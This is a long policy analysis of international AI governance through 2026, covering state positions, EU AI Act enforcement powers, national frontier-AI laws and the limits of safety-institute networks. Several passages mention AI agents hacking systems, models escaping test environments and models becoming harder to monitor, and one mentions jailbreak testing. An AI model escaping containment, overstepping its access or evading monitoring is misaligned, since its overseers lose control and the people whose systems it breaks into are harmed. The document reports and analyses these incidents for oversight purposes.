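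Japan has been the steadiest supporter. It is the only power in the table to sign all five declarations, and one of only two to sign the November 2026 declaration. It also created the Friends Group for the Hiroshima Process and supported the UN Panel's first report. But none of the leading frontier developers is Japanese, so while Japan can organise meetings and pay for staff, it can do little about an American company that chooses not to report. Japan's support also did not keep the Hiroshima Process in the G7 leaders' texts.

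### India and other developing countries

At the Paris summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "collective, global efforts to establish governance and standards". A year later, the declaration from India's own summit promised cooperation while "respecting national sovereignty" (The National, 2026). India did not sign the Paris Declaration of November 2026 and remains outside the Network.

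Many developing countries support international bodies on AI but want them to put capacity-building ahead of safety. In the UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. In 2025 Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked the Dialogue to address gaps in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills.

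These priorities are reasonable for a government that has few data centres and no frontier developer to regulate. But they can weaken pressure on developers, because a country that hopes for investment from an American or Chinese company has little reason to confront it. Aneja and Gupta object that the UN treats wider access to AI as desirable in itself, which obscures who profits from spreading a "brittle and risky" technology.

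Not every developing country puts access first. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies in September 2026, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. Governments also disagree about who should judge the evidence. Many in the Global South want states to have a strong say over the UN Panel, according to CSIS, while many Western governments prefer independent experts chosen on merit.

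### China's own institutions

China has supported UN-based governance more consistently than any other major power. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days after the American plan, made the UN the main forum. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that month, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as Gokce reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026).

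The organisation's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). They describe it in their agreement as independent and committed to the UN Charter, and António Guterres attended the ceremony. It is a rival to the American-led alliances more than to the UN. Its aim of keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair" is too broad for a developer to know from it what to test or when to stop.

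China also has training to offer members. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places for developing countries. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he called for AI to remain under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security. The remark about national security was a criticism of the United States, which has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. CSIS interprets China's support for the UN as an attempt to weaken American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws. Rules made by consensus would also give Beijing more say than standards that spread with American products.

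China supports AI governance institutions but has not accepted limits on its own developers. When more than 20 leaders called for binding safety measures on advanced AI in September 2026, neither China nor the United States signed, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Both governments object to being constrained, but only the United States says so openly.

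### Rivalry between states

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" at a summit on military AI in February 2026. Suppose two governments would be safer if both slowed their AI developers. Each would still gain an advantage by continuing while the other slowed, and would fall behind if it slowed alone. If neither can check what the other is doing, both continue.

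Officials in Washington describe AI as a race between countries. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote the day before his UN speech, as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Jay Clayton, who leads his AI task force, rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). At a summit on military AI, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding pledge, and China and the United States declined. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest earlier text. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* adds that tension between Washington and its allies also made some countries hesitate.

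But the rivalry began before support collapsed. The United States was already restricting chip exports to China when both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. In September 2026, when talk about winning was at its height, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

The dilemma also explains some refusals better than others. A country that paused development could lose its lead, but reporting incidents or agreeing on how to run a test would put it at little disadvantage. If American officials mainly feared Chinese influence in international bodies, they could have stayed and opposed it there. They listed countering that influence as a goal in their Action Plan, but then tried to reduce the role of the bodies themselves.

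### What the companies wanted

Some evidence suggests that industry pressure weakened governments' resolve. Britain postponed its bill partly to protect investment, so companies influenced the decision whether or not they lobbied for it. The first AI advisers of Trump's second term came from technology investing. At the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025, Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American Action Plan.

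By the autumn of 2026, some of the largest developers were asking for more oversight than the White House would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic went to the UN to ask for it in the same week that Trump dismissed it (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, supported a slowdown but told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

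Despite these public appeals, the companies' lobbyists may have asked for something different in private. A company risks little by calling for global rules that its own government has promised to block. Still, lobbying by the industry as a whole cannot explain Trump's position, because two of its most important members had publicly requested what he refused. Lobbying by companies with different views, such as Meta, might explain it. In Britain, the fear of losing investment is better documented than any direct pressure.

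### Different risks, and too many meetings

Governments also disagree about which AI risks to worry about. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at the UN in 2025, while many other delegations expressed concern about it. Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects. A government that considers catastrophe unlikely has little reason to spend money or political effort on preventing it.

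This explanation was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release, and the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic the same month. American officials now take at least the cyber danger seriously, but they want to manage it themselves. British ministers accepted much graver warnings and still did not pass a law.

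The number of forums makes this harder. In about six weeks of summer 2026, diplomats could attend the G7 summit, the UN Dialogue, two other UN technology meetings in Geneva, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a series of Asia–Pacific meetings. Pax Silica also held a summit in Washington. A small foreign ministry cannot send experts to them all. A government can also point to its attendance at one forum when critics ask why it ignored another.

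Yet the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers had enough diplomats to create new forums. The United States built Pax Silica around growth and secure supply chains, and China built its organisation around development and cooperation. Each chose a forum where it could set the agenda. The crowded calendar therefore looks more like a result of political disagreement than a cause, though it wastes the time of countries that take part in good faith.

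### New governments and new events

The American reversal came soon after a change of government. The Biden administration hosted the Network's first meeting in November 2024, and three months later the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit statement. Party alone does not explain the reversal, since Trump's first administration had supported international principles on AI.

Elections explain much less elsewhere. China's leadership did not change. Britain's Labour government came to power promising tougher rules than its predecessor's, then postponed them.

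Governments have also changed course between elections. The charter of Trump's AI task force reportedly includes a review of whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The Financial Times wrote that Burnham treated AI as "largely peripheral" when he took office in July 2026. By the end of November he was warning MPs of a dangerous tipping point and had created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a commentator who attributed the change to UK AISI's letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

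## Where do binding powers exist, and do they build on these norms?

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a company's model, seek the model's removal from the EU market and fine the company. By early December, press and legal reports had described no formal steps beyond requests for information. California, New York, South Korea and Japan have also passed laws, with much smaller penalties or none. Several of these laws reuse ideas, and sometimes exact phrases, from voluntary norms.

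### What the EU can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

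Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because their models could cause "systemic risk", roughly meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires these providers to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
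- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attacks.

A company can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. One that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show by other adequate means that it complies. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Meta has not, and that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

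If the AI Office doubts that a company is complying, it can take increasingly forceful steps:

1. It discusses the problem informally in a "technical compliance dialogue".
2. It sends a formal request for documents or information.
3. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts, if the information is insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk.
4. It requests changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
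5. It sends the company preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply, and may then impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The European Commission can act faster in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to keep a model off the market temporarily if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage.

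The same regulation lists what the Commission may require access to for an evaluation, including the model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. Testers may receive every level of access that the company's employees have, and the company may have to stop logging what the testers do. UK AISI can get access like this only if a developer agrees.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for companies that withhold information or refuse access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for them.

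### The first requests for information

Large developers were slow to cooperate before the Commission could compel them. An official said in March 2026 that they had been hesitant to share information, even the training-data summaries that the law already required (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

OpenAI and Anthropic were quicker to report the hacking incidents of that summer. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

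The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request or answers it inaccurately.

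By 24 November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By contrast, companies can complete the Hiroshima questionnaire without saying how many incidents they have had. The public may never see the full answers to the Commission's questions, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

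Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers asked EU leaders to use the remaining powers, from evaluations to fines. They argued that the strictest duties still depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations.

That will take staff and equipment. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that it can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University.

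As a member of the Network, the AI Office can also use testing methods it developed with the other members when it conducts an evaluation that a company cannot lawfully refuse.

### A gap before release

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents that prompted these questions. Lawyers contest its reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the dispute as being about models that escape from a test environment.

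The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could therefore argue that the Act does not yet apply to an unreleased model that breaks into someone else's computers during a test. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission's reply would be stronger if the company already sold the same model in the EU.

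The Act may also not apply to models that a company keeps out of Europe. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If that did not count as placing the model on the EU market, the AI Office, like UK AISI, had no right to test it.

### Laws outside the EU

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American statute aimed specifically at frontier developers. It took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

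| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who may inspect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic-risk models | Training-data summary to the public; technical documents and serious incidents to the AI Office | The Commission or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
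| **California, SB 53** | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model to the public; critical incidents to the state | Nobody has a right to test models | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Safety framework to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers but has no power like the EU's to test models | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
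| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | AI businesses serving Korea; safety duties for systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | AI-generated content to users; results of safety measures to the science ministry | The science ministry, which can demand records and visit premises | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| **Japan, AI Promotion Act** | Businesses that develop or use AI | No fixed list; businesses should cooperate with the government | The government may study harmful cases and give advice | None |
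| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify it | States report on how they apply it | No international inspectors | None for companies |

SB 53 covers models that large developers use internally, which the EU's definition leaves in doubt. Developers must assess catastrophic risks from these models and regularly send summaries of the assessments to the state. But California's officials cannot demand access to a model to check a summary. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

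The federal government could also block state AI laws. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit or an act of Congress could make it unenforceable. The federal government itself has relied on requests and individual orders, such as the one that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

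South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a way to respond to accidents. The science ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it for ignoring the order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine would be trivial for a frontier developer.

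The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States and Israel were among the ten that signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. Five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council, must ratify the convention before it enters into force, and it then binds only those that have ratified it.

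Even a state that ratifies the convention may address private companies through "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's duties to them directly. The convention also excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It therefore gives governments a reason to pass laws on AI and human rights, but no new means of inspecting a frontier model.

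### How a safety framework became a legal duty

Publishing a safety framework began as company practice and became a voluntary commitment in Seoul. The EU and California then made it part of their rules in different ways.

| Stage | Must the public see the framework? | Must the company stop if the risk is too high? | What happens if it breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company policies**, from 2023 | The company decides | Some companies promised to pause | Criticism |
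| **Seoul commitments**, May 2024 | Yes, with exceptions for secrets | Yes, "in the extreme" | Criticism |
| **EU Code of Practice**, July 2025 | It goes to the AI Office; the public gets a summary only where needed | Yes | The Commission can enforce the underlying duties in Article 55 |
| **California, SB 53**, September 2025 | Yes, with exceptions for secrets | Only if the company's own framework requires it | A fine |

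Each set of rules includes half of the Seoul promise. Signatories of the EU Code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they share most of the detail only with the AI Office. In California, the public can read a company's whole framework apart from redacted secrets, but the law sets no level of risk at which the company must stop.

California added a duty to "write, implement, comply with" the framework. The state's attorney general can now sue a developer that breaks its own published promise. The developer can still legally change a promise, or drop one such as a pledge to pause, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

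Some of the wording carried over too. In Seoul, companies promised to protect "unreleased model weights", a phrase from their earlier commitments to the White House that also appears in SB 53's list of what a framework must cover. Both the Seoul text and SB 53 require companies to set thresholds for dangerous models, though California replaced "intolerable" risk with catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

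### Where the influence is documented

The influence of the Hiroshima Process on EU law is the easiest to prove. The G7's Hiroshima Code of October 2023 warned of "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects". EU negotiators used the same phrase a few months later in recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, and attributed the risks listed there to "international approaches". Article 56 requires the AI Office to take such approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice.

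California lawmakers wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent. This shows that company practice influenced the law. The Seoul summit probably did too, but companies might have adopted these frameworks without it. California's influence on New York is better documented, since Governor Kathy Hochul said that the RAISE Act built on California's framework.

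Japan's law requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with the purpose of international norms, and the Hiroshima Process is an obvious source of such norms. South Korea passed its act seven months after co-hosting the Seoul summit, and the act's safety duties resemble what companies promised there. But Korean lawmakers had been working on AI bills for years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the summit shaped the act.

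### Do soft norms prepare law or delay it?

Good evidence supports the argument that voluntary norms prepare the way for law. These norms gave legislators tested ideas, vocabulary and a list of risks that many governments already accepted. They also reduced opposition. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53 partly because it and other leading companies already followed similar practices. Under the EU's AI Act, if a provider in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding.

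The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the Hiroshima Process began. The EU would have had an AI law without these norms, though perhaps with weaker or vaguer rules for frontier models.

Critics who think norms delay law can point to Britain, where ministers postponed their promised bill and kept relying on voluntary access to models. The White House's voluntary accord with developers also gives Congress an excuse to wait. But British ministers and Trump both had other reasons to avoid regulation, so the norms may not have caused the delay in either country.

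Voluntary practice may also limit what a law requires, because a law that mostly repeats companies' existing promises is easier to pass than one that adds expensive new duties. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. The law he signed a year later required neither and stayed much closer to what the leading companies already did. Those companies had fought SB 1047 for many reasons, not only the expense of its new duties.

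The evidence suggests that norms help prepare laws, but only where legislators are already determined to act. The EU and California had bills under way or had recently tried to pass one, and the norms helped them fill in the details. Where ministers lacked that determination, a voluntary arrangement made it easier to put off a decision. In both cases, the norms have done more to spread duties to publish than rights to inspect. Of the laws in force by December 2026, only the EU's gives officials a detailed right to access a developer's systems and test a frontier model themselves.

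## What can a network of institutes do without binding authority?

A national institute without legal powers can evaluate a model, find flaws in it, publish results and warn other governments. The Network can make its members' results easier to compare and pass warnings on faster. But if a developer refuses to share a model, repair a flaw or delay a release, neither the institute nor the Network can force it to. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

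### Seven tasks of scrutiny

| Task | What an institute can do alone | What a network can add | What neither can secure without law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain access** | Negotiate with each developer | A joint request from several governments | A right to see the model and its internal records |
| **Measure** | Test any model it can obtain | Shared methods, software and language skills | Versions with reduced safeguards, if the developer objects |
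| **Compare results** | Rank the models it has tested itself | Common scoring, so that findings from different countries can be compared | A duty on developers to report their own tests in the same form |
| **Publish** | Release findings that its agreements allow | A joint report, which spreads the risk of angering a developer | Publication of facts that only the developer holds |
| **Share warnings** | Tell its own government and the developer | Fast contact with other governments | A duty on developers to report incidents |
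| **Demand a fix** | Report a flaw and test again | Pressure from several institutes at once | A repair that the developer does not want to make |
| **Stop a release** | Advise against it | Joint advice | A delay or withdrawal that the developer opposes |

Developers give access partly because they get expert testing in return. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that companies also cooperated because they expected governments to impose stronger rules otherwise. If so, British ministers weakened UK AISI's bargaining position each time they postponed their AI bill. The Network has done little to help with access so far, because its members negotiate with developers separately.

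The Network is most useful for measuring and comparing AI models. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged members to choose work, such as standards, where together they could achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts. The Network's joint tests have shown that changing the settings or scoring can change a result, so without common methods a minister can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a different test.

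Even with common methods, two institutes could agree on a model's score and disagree about whether it is safe to sell.

Institutes need to agree in advance on what to send in a warning. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, sorted the information that the British and American institutes hold by how risky it would be to share. She argued that a common definition of an AI incident is safe and useful to share because later reporting systems will need one. A detailed report of a cyber incident at an AI company is much riskier, since a leak could show thieves how to steal a model. A less detailed version might be safe to share, such as one that tells partners which product was involved and which systems to check without describing the attack.

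However, an institute can only pass on what it knows. It learns of an incident inside a company if the company reports it, an employee talks or a victim notices.

When a developer will not fix a flaw, an institute can repeat the test and say publicly that the flaw remains. Other public bodies may be able to use older laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but it starts after the harm.

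Britain and the United States have shown how much the power to stop a release depends on the host country. In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked developers not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June, by contrast, had legal force even without an AI safety law because the department used export controls, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

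An institute's findings might prompt an order of this kind, but the institute cannot issue one. A foreign institute has even less influence over such orders. Legal scholars cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart consider this improvised action less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation.

### A hypothetical refusal

Suppose a company in country A has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and plans to sell it worldwide in six weeks. The institute in country B asks for an early copy to find out how well the model can attack a computer network and how easily a criminal could get past its safeguards. The company has already given a copy to A's institute, but it declines B's request, and no law in B obliges it to help.

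**Using A's results** would take the least effort. *Safer together*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy website before the Network's first meeting, suggests that members could recognise one another's evaluations. A developer would then not have to repeat the same test in every country. If A's institute shared its findings, B might learn within days that the model could take over a small company's computer network.

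But A's institute might refuse too. Thurnherr advised the British and American institutes not to share results with the whole Network before a model's release, at least by default. The developer could lose trust in an institute that shared them, and a leak could help commercial or national rivals. She left room for sharing with a few trusted allies, so B's chances of getting the results would depend on its relationship with A.

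Borrowed results also cover only what A's testers examined. If they worked in English, B would learn nothing about how well the safeguards work in its own language. B could instead send its own tests to A's institute and ask for the results and transcripts. This should be technically feasible because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, several national institutes already use Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI created. The company would probably still have to agree, but it would not have to send the model abroad.

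Relying on A carries a longer-term risk. *Safer together* warned in 2024 that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could end cooperation between institutes. B might save money on testing for years, then have no team of its own when A stops cooperating.

**Testing after release** needs nobody's permission if the model goes on general sale, because B's institute can buy access like any other customer and attack the safeguards. UK AISI set a good precedent in May 2024, when it published findings on five publicly available models and reported that all were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Some gave harmful answers even without attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

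As with any public product, B could not see what the model would be able to do if it didn't refuse a request. B's results would also come late. If the tests took four weeks, criminals would already have had access to the product for those four weeks. The company might even close B's account if its terms forbid attempts to break the safeguards.

If the company instead published the model's weights, B could run the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. But so could anyone else, and the company could not recall the copies. B would have its best access only after the release, too late for its findings to affect that decision.

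**Procurement conditions** would use B's power as a customer. Its government could refuse to buy any model its institute had not tested, and could ask for internal test records in the contract. Ministries may be able to do this under existing purchasing rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI play a related role by helping to set requirements for the firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. A national accreditation body would then certify firms that meet them.

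This option would reveal as much as the contract required, but only for products the government wanted to buy. Its strength depends on how much of the company's revenue is at stake. If B's ministries spend €50 million a year with a company whose revenue is €20 billion, they account for 0.25% of its sales, and the company may prefer to lose the contract. B would then have to use a weaker product, while its banks and hospitals could still buy the untested one. Ten governments with the same condition would be harder to ignore, and the Network's members already have enough common methods to write such a condition.

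If B publicized the refusal, customers, journalists and legislators would learn that the company had refused a test, and some might ask why, but they would learn nothing about the model. B would also risk its relationship with the company, which might refuse the next request as well. That risk is smaller if B regularly publishes a list of the models it has requested and received, because a refusal then appears as a routine entry rather than an accusation.

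It is hard to know how well publicity works. Britain regained its access to American models in October 2026 after weeks of embarrassing press reports, but its ministers had also been lobbying in private.

Of these options, only a market access law would give B a right to access the model. B's parliament could require developers to submit powerful models for testing before selling them there, and to give the institute access to internal records and versions with reduced safeguards. The institute would learn far more than it could as a customer.

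The law would take months or years to pass, too late for this release. It would also need staff to carry out the tests and a penalty large enough to matter. A company could respond by not launching in B. B's businesses would then lose the product, and its institute would lose the chance to test it after release. A large market such as the EU can take this risk more easily than a small country.

All five options assume that the company made the decision. If A's government had asked the company to refuse, B would gain little by threatening the company's contracts or reputation and would have to negotiate with A instead.

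B's best short-term plan is probably to ask A's institute to run some of B's tests, prepare the rest to run on launch day, and publicly record the refusal. At best, this would give B a partial picture before release and a better one soon afterwards. Procurement conditions would help with later models. None of these steps would let B delay the launch if the results were alarming.

### Where other international bodies get their force

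Other international bodies check conduct without a world government behind them. Three of them rely on different sources of pressure.

| Body | What it checks | How it checks | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial Action Task Force (FATF)** | Governments' measures against money laundering and terrorist financing | Experts from other countries review each government, and the FATF lists weak performers publicly | Banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier |
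| **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** | Whether governments divert nuclear material to weapons | Its own inspectors visit sites, take samples and install cameras and seals | Binding agreements, with the possibility of referral to the UN Security Council |
| **Basel Committee on Banking Supervision** | Whether members' banking rules match agreed standards | It reviews the rules and publishes grades | National regulators enforce the standards on banks |

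The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) looks the most promising model for a body without legal powers. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it has no founding treaty. Its reviewers examine whether a government has the right laws and whether its measures work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". A listed country's banks may face extra checks and higher costs when they deal with foreign banks, which gives its government a reason to improve.

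The Network has no public list, and its members do not formally review one another or the developers. It could list companies that refuse tests, but getting anyone to act on the list would be harder. Foreign banks respond to the FATF's lists because their own regulators expect them to. No comparable group has to treat an untested AI model as a risk, though government buyers and insurers could start to do so. The United States might also object to a list on which American companies were likely to appear.

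The IAEA has the strongest right to inspect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must make agreements that let its inspectors verify their nuclear material. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. But a state can still refuse to cooperate if it is willing to face the consequences. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month.

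The Network has no inspectors and no agreements that would give them access. It also lacks an agreed threshold for danger. The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities" of material, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Institutes can measure how many hacking tasks a model completes, but they have not agreed on how many should cause alarm.

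The Basel Committee resembles the Network most closely. Central banks and bank regulators meet there to agree on technical standards, such as the minimum share of a bank's funding from its owners' capital. These standards have no legal force until members write them into national rules. Regulators can then make a bank raise more capital or limit its dividends.

In 2014 the Basel Committee's assessors graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the agreed standard, but the Committee could not make the EU change them. European regulators could still enforce their version on every bank in the EU. Most members of the Network, with the exception of the EU, cannot enforce an agreed testing standard on developers in this way.

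That exception shows how technical guidance could gain legal weight. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argued that standards could help governments put AI regulation into practice and give evaluators a common baseline. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a company's evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they claim to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers to these requirements in its guide. If the AI Office treated the Network's methods as a good way to meet them, developers would have a legal reason to follow guidance that is voluntary everywhere else.

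China and the United States both belong to the FATF, the IAEA and the Basel Committee, but China is not a member of the Network. A Basel-style standard from the Network would therefore bind Chinese developers only where other countries applied it to them.

### Should institutes stay separate from regulators?

Most institutes began as technical bodies without regulatory powers. Araujo, Fort and Guest defended this choice in 2024, arguing that a small body of experts can move faster than a large bureaucracy and avoid many of the political fights over regulating an important industry. They added that such a body may more easily recruit researchers who want to work on models rather than enforcement. They expected most countries to do better by keeping their institutes out of regulation, but recognised the EU as an exception.

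The other main argument for institutes without binding authority is trust. An engineer may speak more openly about a weak safeguard to a tester who wants to help fix it than to an official who could fine the company. Thurnherr warned that institutes without legal powers could lose access if they handled companies' secrets carelessly. Without a right to information, institutes may also not know what to ask for.

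The same dependence is the best argument against the arrangement. A government institute that relies on a company to voluntarily share its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Auditors face a similar pressure. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can continue working with them.

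Critics call the more serious form of this problem capture, in which officials gradually come to serve the industry they are supposed to watch. Shared careers can contribute, since institutes recruit from the small group of people who know how to build frontier models. Araujo and colleagues took the concern seriously and noted that a comfortable voluntary relationship might also make governments less willing to regulate. They recommended greater transparency and leaving regulatory decisions to another agency.

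They also saw a case for combining the roles. Regulators with testers in the same building would probably write better technical rules and be harder to mislead. The AI Office comes closest to this model. But it has only had enforcement powers over frontier models since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies have become less open with its technical staff.

The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with power to delay or prohibit a model's release. UK AISI would supply technical evidence and ministers would decide which risks society should accept, so testers would not have to make that political judgement.

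Separating the institute from the regulator would not fully solve the problem of trust, because the regulator would want to see the institute's findings and companies would know that anything they told a tester could end up in an enforcement case. Parliament would need to specify which findings the institute must pass on. For instance, it might require the institute to report any severe danger that has not been fixed, but allow testers and developers to discuss early drafts and minor flaws in confidence.

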